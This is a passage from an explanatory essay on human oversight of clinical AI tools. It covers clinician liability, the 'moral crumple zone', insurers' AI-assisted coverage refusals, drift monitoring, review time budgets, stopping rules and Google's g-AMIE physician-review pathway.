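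On this analysis, the endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule faces less legal risk than Toro-Tobon and colleagues suggest. If competent endocrinologists would leave a cyst that looks like that alone, she has a defence even if the software turns out to be right.

Jurors may be more likely to blame a clinician for missing something that an AI flagged. In a 2025 experiment in the journal NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. About 73% sided with the patient when an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it too. The participants read a short description and heard no lawyers or expert witnesses, so the difference might be smaller in a real trial. Still, the result gives clinicians a reason to worry about how a jury would judge a decision to override a flag.

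The earlier inequality for the thyroid nodule included $L$, her extra liability if she overrides the flag and misses a cancer. It left out any liability for following a wrong flag. Call that $K$. If $p$ is the probability of cancer, the two pressures balance when

$$pL = (1-p)K.$$

With the earlier values of $p = 0.02$ and $L = 50$, this gives $K \approx 1$, or 2% of $L$. So even a slight chance of having to answer for needless biopsies would offset her fear of missing a cancer. But in practice $K$ may be close to zero, since a patient is usually relieved by the result of a needless biopsy and has little reason to sue.

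The standard of care can also change. If most endocrinologists come to rely on such tools, competent practice will mean following the tool's flag, and a clinician who overrides it will have to justify doing so. Clinicians could then be liable for a decision that would have been legally safe ten years earlier.

Patients can also sue the hospital or the developer. A new EU directive treats software as a product, so a patient injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. American law on defective software is less settled, and the clinician is often the easiest to sue because she has insurance and is named in the record.

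### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied the nurses working with Duke's sepsis tool, calls this pattern a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a person who barely controls an automated system can similarly take the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the people who built it.

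One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing everyone on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, so the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, and many accounts blamed them. Without denying the errors, Elish points out that automation had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand, then returned control to them at the hardest moment.

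An endoscopist could be in a similar position if years of using polyp-detection software had weakened her skill and the software failed. Adam Hart came closer to that position. If he had given the woman on dialysis the full dose of fluid and she had died, the record would have shown what he did but might have included little about the alert or his supervisor's instructions. Utah has at least promised not to discipline the physicians whose names go on Doctronic's prescription renewals.

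A clinician who is blamed for harm is in a crumple zone only if she could not realistically have prevented it, and someone has to establish that case by case. A physician who had time, information and authority, and who ignored an obvious contraindication, deserves to answer for the harm.

### The case against relying on clinicians

Toro-Tobon and colleagues make this argument about health care as a whole. They note that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. This brings potentially valuable tools into use sooner, but it moves responsibility for their safety from developers to doctors who are already short of time. Under the American exemption for decision support, for example, the developer avoids an FDA review because a clinician is supposed to be able to check the product.

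Price, who also worked on the liability table, doubts that she can. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument that most clinicians lack the expertise or the time. He describes an algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where its developers built it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's environment instead of signs of disease. A doctor looking at one X-ray has almost no chance of discovering this. She often couldn't tell from the documentation whether a tool had been tried on patients like hers either, because fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.

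In the Lancet article *Who's really in the loop*, which calls human oversight "symbolic reassurance", Abulibdeh and colleagues add that some harms are invisible to any single reviewer. A tool might work acceptably for women and for Black patients but badly for Black women. Each clinician would see a few errors, and only someone comparing results across many patients could find the pattern. They also point out that in many poorer countries, clinicians have so many patients that constant human oversight is unrealistic and may increase risk.

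The critics broadly agree about the problem but favour different remedies. In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, well-defined tasks. In the long term, he wants regulators to test AI on the assumption that nobody will correct it, and experts to check random samples once it is in use. Such systems could then serve clinics with few specialists. Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give communities the power to suspend harmful ones. Price's proposal depends on good testing, while theirs depends on institutions that will pay for mistakes or listen to the people affected.

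The experiments particularly support the critics' claim that individual clinicians are poor at noticing when software has gone wrong, but they don't show that review is worthless. A physician who knew one fact about the woman in Nevada prevented serious harm without needing to understand how the alert worked.

The best reply to the critics is that if the law removed the clinician's duty to review, there might be nobody at the bedside with both a reason and the power to stop a harmful treatment. A liable hospital can compensate the patient's family a year later, but a hospital committee isn't at the bedside to notice a dialysis catheter. Parsons and Rodman make the related point that someone must answer for a departure from textbook care. Patients also need a person they can question, and an organisation preparing to defend a lawsuit may give them poor answers.

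The reply is convincing about care of the individual patient, but it doesn't justify making her clinician the guarantor of the software. A physician can answer for what they knew or should have noticed about the patient, the developer for how often the tool is wrong and for whom it fails, and the hospital for whether staff had the time and authority to disagree with it. The critics' proposals are compatible with the clinician keeping the first of these duties. If responsibility is split, each party may blame the others while the patient waits for compensation, so the law would have to let her claim from any one of them and leave them to divide the bill.

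### Coverage decisions as a test

Human review may be nominal when health insurers decide what to pay for, because the volume of claims is high, the reviewer never meets the patient, and the company saves money when she approves a refusal. In *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down*, Knight writes that American insurers process more than five billion claims a year. She describes reviewers who examine the most complex cases, check the rest for irregularities and approve the whole batch, after which the system records a name and a time. Her employer sells software to insurers, so it gains if they see this as a problem.

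The best-known dispute concerns nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used it for older people in Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of public insurance. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the company, alleging that it relied on the estimates to cut off payment against the advice of patients' doctors. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle. According to the complaint, the insurer stopped paying after 19 days of therapy, and his family paid for his care until he died about a year later.

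UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide to the care a patient may need, and coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria. In February 2025, a federal judge dismissed several claims but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of good faith to continue. The judge did not decide whether the allegations are true.

According to the complaint, patients won over 90% of their appeals, but only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. The 90% can't be the error rate for all refusals, since people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate may be more important. At that rate, 1,000 refusals would lead to about two appeals. If only a tenth of the other 998 refusals were wrong, about 100 people would have lost care they were entitled to, while the appeals would have helped two people at most.

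The case depends on how free the company's staff were to disagree with the estimate. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. If employees had to meet such a target, they could barely adjust for a patient who was recovering slowly, even though a human formally made every decision.

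Several states now regulate such reviews. Arizona's HB 2175, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to individually review each refusal on grounds of medical necessity. Knight reports that the director must exercise independent medical judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. A 2025 Texas law is stricter about AI. Pierce reports in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* that it bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" and lets the state's insurance department audit their use of it.

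A director who reads the software's recommendation and glances at one page of notes could claim that she hasn't relied "solely" on the recommendation. The Texas rule would be harder to evade, because software that strongly influences a refusal has arguably made that decision in part. Neither law would necessarily have helped Lokken, even if he had lived in one of these states, because federal law overrides most state rules for Medicare Advantage.

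Individual review also takes a lot of staff time. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at another insurer, Cigna, had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system used simple sorting, not AI. At 1.2 seconds each, one doctor can refuse 1,000 claims in 20 minutes. If a proper review takes ten minutes and each doctor reviews for seven hours a day, the same 1,000 claims would take 24 doctors a full day. A regulator could therefore learn a good deal about compliance by comparing the number of refusals with the number of doctors reviewing them.

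At its annual meeting in June 2026, the American Medical Association adopted policies opposing the use of autonomous or semi-autonomous AI as a substitute for physician review of coverage. The AMA also wants insurers to disclose the clinical logic, data and guidelines behind each refusal, and it wants audits every year and after significant changes to a model. Disclosure would help patients most, because it would give them something specific to contest. Requiring physician review adds little if the physician works to a target like the one STAT described.

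Arizona's rule applies only to refusals, so an insurer can still let software approve claims by itself. The rule therefore requires human review where a mistake would hurt the patient, since a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. Hospitals can rarely divide decisions this way, because extra treatment can also endanger a patient, as it did after the sepsis alert in Nevada.

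## Design requirements for human judgement in a care pathway

European law will require hospitals to give the people overseeing AI the competence, authority and support to do so, but hospitals must work out what that means on an ordinary shift. Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen offer a more practical standard in a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine. The Duke Health AI Evaluation & Governance Program's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* lists their four conditions for a clinician's judgement to protect patients. The clinician must know the system, have time to assess its outputs, have the authority to challenge them and be able to intervene in practice.

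All four have to hold at once. If each held in 80% of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in only 41%. But they probably fail together, because staff on a short-staffed night shift have less time, and more of them are temporary and don't know the tool.

### How to tell when a condition is missing

A reviewer needs to know what the tool is for, which patients it handles badly and which facts it never receives, but not how its developers built the model. The American Medical Informatics Association's draft *Proposed Policy Positions* suggests labels like those on medicines, with indications and contraindications. The label should also give the tool's current error rate in the hospital using it. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment had an accuracy figure from elsewhere, and most kept trusting the AI when that figure no longer applied.

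An auditor could ask ten nurses on a cancer ward whether their sepsis alert allows for leukaemia. If they can't answer, they lack knowledge they need, even if all ten have completed the training. Staff may not know the hospital's own rules either. TechTarget's *GenAI governance falling behind rapid provider adoption* reports a March 2026 survey of 355 physicians and nurses, published by Wolters Kluwer Health, which sells products to hospitals. In the survey, 27% said their organisation had a published policy on generative AI. Of those, 22% (about 6% of the whole sample) knew of a policy that divided responsibilities between clinicians and AI tools. Some of the others may work in hospitals with good policies that they have never heard of and so can't use.

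An auditor could check whether clinicians have enough time for review by comparing how long each output was open with how long it takes to read. At 240 words a minute, a physician reads about 80 words in 20 seconds, so if a tool writes 300-word summaries and physicians typically approve them in 20 seconds, most of the text goes unread. A hospital has to reserve time for review in the rota, because otherwise clinicians will have to take it from the next patient's appointment.

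Authority means that the hospital's rules let the person who would carry out a recommendation pause it without asking permission. The auditor could count the steps needed to accept a recommendation and to override one, and compare override rates by job. If physicians override one alert in ten and nurses who handle similar alerts never do, the nurses probably aren't free to disagree. A low override rate for everyone is harder to interpret, since the tool may be accurate.

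Clinicians' ability to intervene depends on when they review the tool's output. Once a drug has reached the patient, a review can reveal a mistake but can't prevent it. An auditor can check this by comparing the time of each review with the time the output took effect. Clinicians also need a way to work without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* lists being able to "proceed safely when the system is unavailable" as a condition for oversight. A hospital could test this by switching the tool off for a planned morning, which would also show whether staff have kept the skills they need.

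Planting errors, either in a simulation or in live outputs that a second person intercepts before they reach a patient, is a more direct test of whether review works. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, recommend tracking how often clinicians follow wrong advice, how often they override advice, and how long they spend checking it. They also cite a retrospective study of Kenyan clinics in which reviewers found harmful language-model recommendations in 115 of 1,469 visits. Of these, 67 appeared in the final record, so clinicians had kept out about 42%. Patients may not have received every recommendation in the record, but the figure is better evidence about oversight in those clinics than a list of trained staff would be.

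### Four loops

AMIA calls the concept of a human in the loop "widely endorsed but poorly defined" and proposes four loops instead of one. The table shows how they apply to a sepsis alert.

| Loop | What people do in it | A question about a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Clinicians and patients help to design and refine the tool | Did anyone ask nurses which patients the protocol could harm? |
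| Clinical | Staff receive the output and accept, modify or override it | Who gets the alert, and can that person pause the fluids? |
| Governance | The organisation decides what to deploy and which trade-offs to accept | Who decided that an alert should trigger a large dose of fluid? |
| Learning | Someone monitors performance, manages updates and answers for changes | Who would notice if false alarms doubled? |

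Adam Hart, the nurse in Nevada, worked only in the clinical loop, but the protocol he objected to belonged to the governance loop. Better training in how the algorithm worked wouldn't have given him the power to change the protocol.

AMIA also describes software as generally lower risk when a clinician stands between it and the patient. This is hard to reconcile with its argument that "clinician checks output" is not enough. A hospital should count the clinician as a safeguard only after measuring how many errors the clinician catches. AMIA's positions are proposals, and it offers no evidence that hospitals with all four loops have better results. The scheme is still useful for finding where a failure began.

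The learning loop matters because one clinician sees too few cases to notice *drift*, a change in a tool's performance as patients, practice or software change. If the share of a tool's alerts that are correct fell from 40% to 25%, a clinician who gets ten alerts a month would see an average of 2.5 correct ones instead of four. But she would see two or fewer in about one month in six even if the tool's performance had not changed, so she has little reason to suspect drift. In a hospital with 100 such clinicians, correct alerts would fall from about 400 a month to 250, which would be hard to mistake for chance. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a real example in the US veterans' health system, where a deployed model's false positives increased over time.

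In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar division by time scale. In their example, an AI looks for bleeding on head scans. Emergency clinicians and radiologists use its output, a senior radiologist audits their decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for drift. They define oversight as a deliberate activity, so a hospital has to assign people to it and train them. They also warn of arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

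### How much to ask of individual clinicians

Official guidance still places heavy demands on individuals. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI clinical use guide* (2025) tells clinicians to educate themselves on how AI tools operate, through their organisation or elsewhere. The Commission considers it essential that each clinician understands how a tool might affect care. The researcher van Voorst, quoted by AMIA, thinks it unrealistic to expect caregivers to understand algorithms fully enough to oversee them. Price, in work summarised by The Regulatory Review, and the Lancet article *Who's really in the loop* express even more scepticism about depending on clinicians.

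Some of the Australian advice is worth keeping. A small practice may have no data team or safety committee, and its doctors will use language models anyway. The guide also tells clinicians to follow their organisation's governance and smaller organisations to set some up, so it doesn't leave everything to the individual. And if a committee takes charge of oversight, a clinician may assume somebody else has checked.

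The dispute is easier to settle for particular tasks than for vigilance in general. A clinician can reasonably be expected to notice that a summary mentions an operation her patient never had, but not to notice that a software update has made the tool worse for older women. A practice too small to detect such changes could limit itself to tools whose performance someone else monitors, or pool its results with other practices.

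### Oversight after launch

Hospitals seem to put more effort into approving AI tools than into monitoring them afterwards. Yesil's (2026) blog post, *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all of the projects involved doctors during development and testing, but none reported a formal mechanism for continued clinician oversight after launch. The headline overstates this finding, because some projects may have had oversight that the studies didn't report. The post is also short and second-hand, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

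*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of a national sample of American hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, though most of these lacked continuous checks for drift. The same review describes a COVID-19 diagnostic model whose area under the curve was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. Variation of this size could be chance, so a hospital would need to decide in advance how large a fall would be cause for concern.

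*Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* applied a readiness checklist retrospectively to two NHS deployments. When the tools went live, procurement and the handling of patient data were relatively complete, but staff readiness, local validation, and plans for monitoring and stopping the tools were less complete. Two deployments are too few to represent the NHS, and the researchers didn't test whether different assessors would score the checklist alike. The pattern is still plausible, because a hospital has to complete procurement paperwork before it signs a contract but can start using a tool without deciding when it would stop.

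Research has a similar gap. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of evaluations of agentic AI, meaning software that carries out several steps towards a goal by itself. The meta-analysis found that 83% of the evaluations measured technical correctness and only 5% looked at behaviour over time.

Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 review that found 77 organisational frameworks for healthcare AI, many with limited use in practice. They acknowledge that little evidence shows governance reduces harm to patients, and they call their own proposals "testable safeguards". A hospital that adopts one of these frameworks should therefore measure whether it helps, just as it would measure whether the AI helps.

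### A time budget for review

Interviews by Aránguiz Dias and colleagues with 20 developers, clinicians and researchers suggest that even systems sold as autonomous agents currently work under near-total human oversight. That oversight takes staff time. If a tool produces 200 outputs a day and each needs three minutes of review, the work takes ten hours. At 20 seconds each, it takes about 67 minutes, which fits into a working day, but 20 seconds gives the reviewer little time to open the patient's record.

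Let $N$ be the number of outputs a day, $t$ the minutes each one needs, $S$ the number of reviewers and $T$ the minutes each reviewer has for the task. The plan is feasible only if

$$Nt \le ST.$$

If the hospital has 200 outputs to review, each review takes three minutes, and each reviewer has an hour, it needs ten reviewers. One reviewer can properly review only 20 outputs in that time.

The hospital could raise the threshold for an alert so that the tool produces fewer of them. Clinicians might then give each remaining alert more attention, since Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite evidence that clinicians accept fewer alerts as notifications repeat. However, the tool would fail to flag some patients who need help. A higher threshold suits a tool that raises many false alarms but not one that drafts replies to patients, because every patient message needs an answer.

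Reviewing by risk keeps all the outputs but gives most of the review time to the most dangerous ones, much as the MASAI trial gave high-scoring mammograms a second reader. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, suggests that administrative tasks might need only an audit afterwards, while diagnosis and treatment need checks beforehand. A hospital can also examine a random sample closely to monitor the tool. The table compares these options using invented numbers. Ten of the 200 outputs contain a serious error, and seven of those are among the 30 that the hospital ranks as riskiest. A three-minute review catches 60% of errors and a 20-second one catches 20%.

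| Arrangement | Review time per day | Errors caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes for every output | 10 hours | 6 |
| 20 seconds for every output | 1 hour 7 minutes | 2 |
| Three minutes for the riskiest 30, 20 seconds for the rest | 2 hours 27 minutes | 4.8 |
| Three minutes for a random 20, none for the rest | 1 hour | 0.6 |

Sorting by risk catches 80% as many errors as a full review in about a quarter of the time. This result depends on how well the ranking identifies errors. If the riskiest 30 contained only 15% of the errors, as a random 30 would, this arrangement would catch 2.6 errors a day, hardly more than the 20-second review. Someone also has to do the sorting, so it may just move the work to other people. Sebin and Karaman Sebin note that triage can reduce alerts to physicians while giving other staff more to do.

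Random sampling protects few of the patients whose outputs contain errors, but it can show that the tool is getting worse. Reviewers would examine 400 outputs over 20 working days and find errors in about 3% of them, or about 6% if the true error rate doubled. Comparing a month before the doubling with a month after it would have roughly an even chance of showing a statistically significant change. Sampling is therefore reasonable for outputs whose errors do little harm or are easy to reverse, but it would be a poor choice for prescriptions that could kill a patient.

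The remaining choice is to hire more reviewers, and the business case for the tool should include their time. If software saves a physician two minutes of writing per message but each draft takes three minutes to check, properly reviewing 200 messages a day takes 200 minutes more than the software saves. The software might still be worth having if its messages are better, but it won't free any time. A hospital that has already promised the savings to its finance department will be under pressure to accept the 20-second review, even though it may be only nominal.

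### The physician after the interview

Google has tested a pathway in which a physician reviews the case after the AI has interviewed the patient. In July 2025, Google researchers described guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, a version of the company's conversational diagnostic system. It interviews the patient by text about symptoms and medical history, but may not give individual medical advice. It then writes a case summary with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A primary care physician reads this, edits the plan and decides whether to approve it, and remains accountable for the decision.

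The researchers tested g-AMIE in a randomised, blinded simulation with actors as patients and 60 scenarios. Two comparison groups, one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and the other of primary care physicians, had the same job of interviewing patients without giving advice and writing up the case for an overseeing physician. g-AMIE did better than both groups at the interviews, the summaries and the proposed diagnoses and plans. The decisions after a physician's review were also better when g-AMIE had done the interview.

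The guardrail probably disadvantaged the human clinicians. Doctors normally test their ideas by explaining them to the patient, and few have practised taking a history without giving advice. The researchers acknowledge that the study doesn't reproduce existing practice and probably underestimates what clinicians can do. They also report that overseeing g-AMIE took physicians less time than holding a consultation themselves, but the consultations came from earlier work, so the comparison wasn't randomised. The patients were actors, so nobody knows whether real patients would fare better.

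The g-AMIE pathway gets the timing right. The physician makes her decision before the patient receives any advice, and she doesn't have to make it while he waits. But she depends on an interview she didn't conduct, and even a careful reading of the summary may not reveal what the AI never asked. She also sees the AI's diagnosis before forming her own. A hospital could let her read the conversation first and open the proposed plan afterwards, though this would take back some of the time saved.

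It would also help to know what the physician's review adds, which would require blinded judges to compare g-AMIE's draft plans with the same plans after the physicians' edits. Comparing g-AMIE with human interviewers can't show this, because a physician reviewed the work of all three groups. If the edits made no difference, the hospital would be paying for accountability, which may be worth having, but it shouldn't describe the review as a check on accuracy.

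### Seven steps and the evidence for them

The steps below are in the order a hospital would have to take them. The evidence for them is uneven, and researchers have directly tested only one step, the order of information, in randomised experiments.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Define what review is for | Argued only |
| Place the person where a decision can still change | Argued only, with support from individual cases |
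| Choose the order of information | Trial-tested, with mixed results |
| Make overrides cheap and record them | Argued only, with one service's account |
| Monitor error rates centrally | Observational evidence of the problem, little that monitoring reduces harm |
| Set rules for stopping | Argued only |
| Give patients a route to a human | Argued only |

**A hospital should define what review is for.** Gaube and colleagues distinguish three goals of increasing difficulty. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, she finds inadequate outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, she and the system do better together than either does alone, which also requires her to accept good outputs. A hospital that only wants a safe handover should measure how quickly and how well people take over. If it wants synergy,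 it needs both shares in the reviewer formula, the share of wrong outputs she overrides and the share of correct outputs she overrides. Review can also be meant to bring in the patient's values, in which case the hospital should check whether anyone spoke to the patient.

**Human review should happen while the decision can still change.** *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify who reviews, when, with what information and authority, and how they document it. For a polyp detector, review should happen while the camera is still in the bowel. For a screening programme that clears scans without a human reader, it should happen at the meeting that sets the cut-off. *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* describes a system that reads prostate MRI scans and can rule out disease. The system sends uncertain scans to manual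 review by default, and a user who sees a poor image can also send the case to a radiologist and record why. The default referral relies less on people noticing problems, but it works only if the software can detect when its results are uncertain.

**Order of information.** Asking for the clinician's view first didn't help in the heart-sound experiment, but people judging skin conditions deferred less to the AI when they answered first. Because these results are mixed, a hospital should test both orders on its own cases, including some with planted errors. If the clinician goes first, the software should produce its analysis without access to her view. Another option is to withhold some of the AI's recommendations, which Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite as a method that reduces automation bias.

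**Overrides should be quick to make and recorded.** A hospital can reduce the work of justifying an override, $B$ in the thyroid example, by asking for only a one-line reason and making an override take no longer than an acceptance. Dangerous overrides, such as declining treatment for a patient in shock, should probably still require some extra work, but a call to a colleague would be more useful there than a form.

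The records are useful only if someone reads them. In Pulse+IT, Dr Luckraj, a former chief medical officer at Healthdirect Australia, calls the "clinician override feedback loop" one of the most valuable forms of governance in her service, which used AI to triage large numbers of patients. This is one leader's opinion of her own programme. Overrides can't reveal errors that the clinician and the AI both made, so the hospital also has to examine a sample of accepted outputs.

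**A central team should monitor error rates**, but its time is also limited. TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management* reports that Inova Health in Virginia uses about 70 AI features and adds at least 12 a month, a rate that would double the number in six months. Inova used to track them in Word documents and spreadsheets. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 uses of AI and a dedicated team that tests the riskier ones before launch and monitors them afterwards. Both now use the same commercial platform, and Mount Sinai is still testing whether it reduces the work. Automated monitoring can count alerts and overrides with little staff time, but a clinician usually has to spend time deciding which outputs were wrong.

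A hospital that can't monitor its AI tools should use fewer of them. It should also count errors separately for each patient group and software version, because a tool with a good average can still fail one group or have become worse since an update.

**Stopping rules.** Managers who have paid for a tool may explain away early signs of trouble, so they should agree beforehand on what would make them suspend it. Suppose a hospital checks 100 outputs a week and expects serious errors in 2% of them. It could suspend the tool in any week with six or more. At a steady 2% error rate, this would happen by chance less than once a year on average. If the rate rose to 8%, there would be an 82% chance of suspension in the first week. These figures count only the errors that checkers find. A stricter hospital could choose five, but it would suspend the tool needlessly more often.

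Some events should trigger action the first time they happen. Sebin and Karaman Sebin's criteria include a single *sentinel event*, a case of severe harm that calls for immediate investigation. They suggest responses ranging from narrowing the tool's use to returning to an earlier version or withdrawing it. Someone must have the power to take these steps at night and at weekends. A staged release, like the one in Utah, makes it easier to stop using the tool because fewer patients depend on it in its early months.

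**Patients should have a route to a human.** Most patients seem to expect one. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites an international survey in which 92.3% of patients considered oversight by an endoscopist necessary. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* goes further, proposing that patients be able to find out who is answerable for a decision, have it reconsidered and receive a remedy if it was wrong. Yu thinks these protections should grow with the AI's authority and with how severe and irreversible the harm could be. A patient needs access to a physician if software has refused them pain relief, but not if they dislike the tone of an automated appointment reminder.

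Yu accepts that only experience will show whether such rights protect anyone. Hospitals could begin to find out by having a member of staff request a human review as a patient might, without warning the department, and record how long it takes to reach someone who can change the decision. They should also count how many patients request a review, since even a fair process corrects few wrong decisions if hardly anyone uses it.
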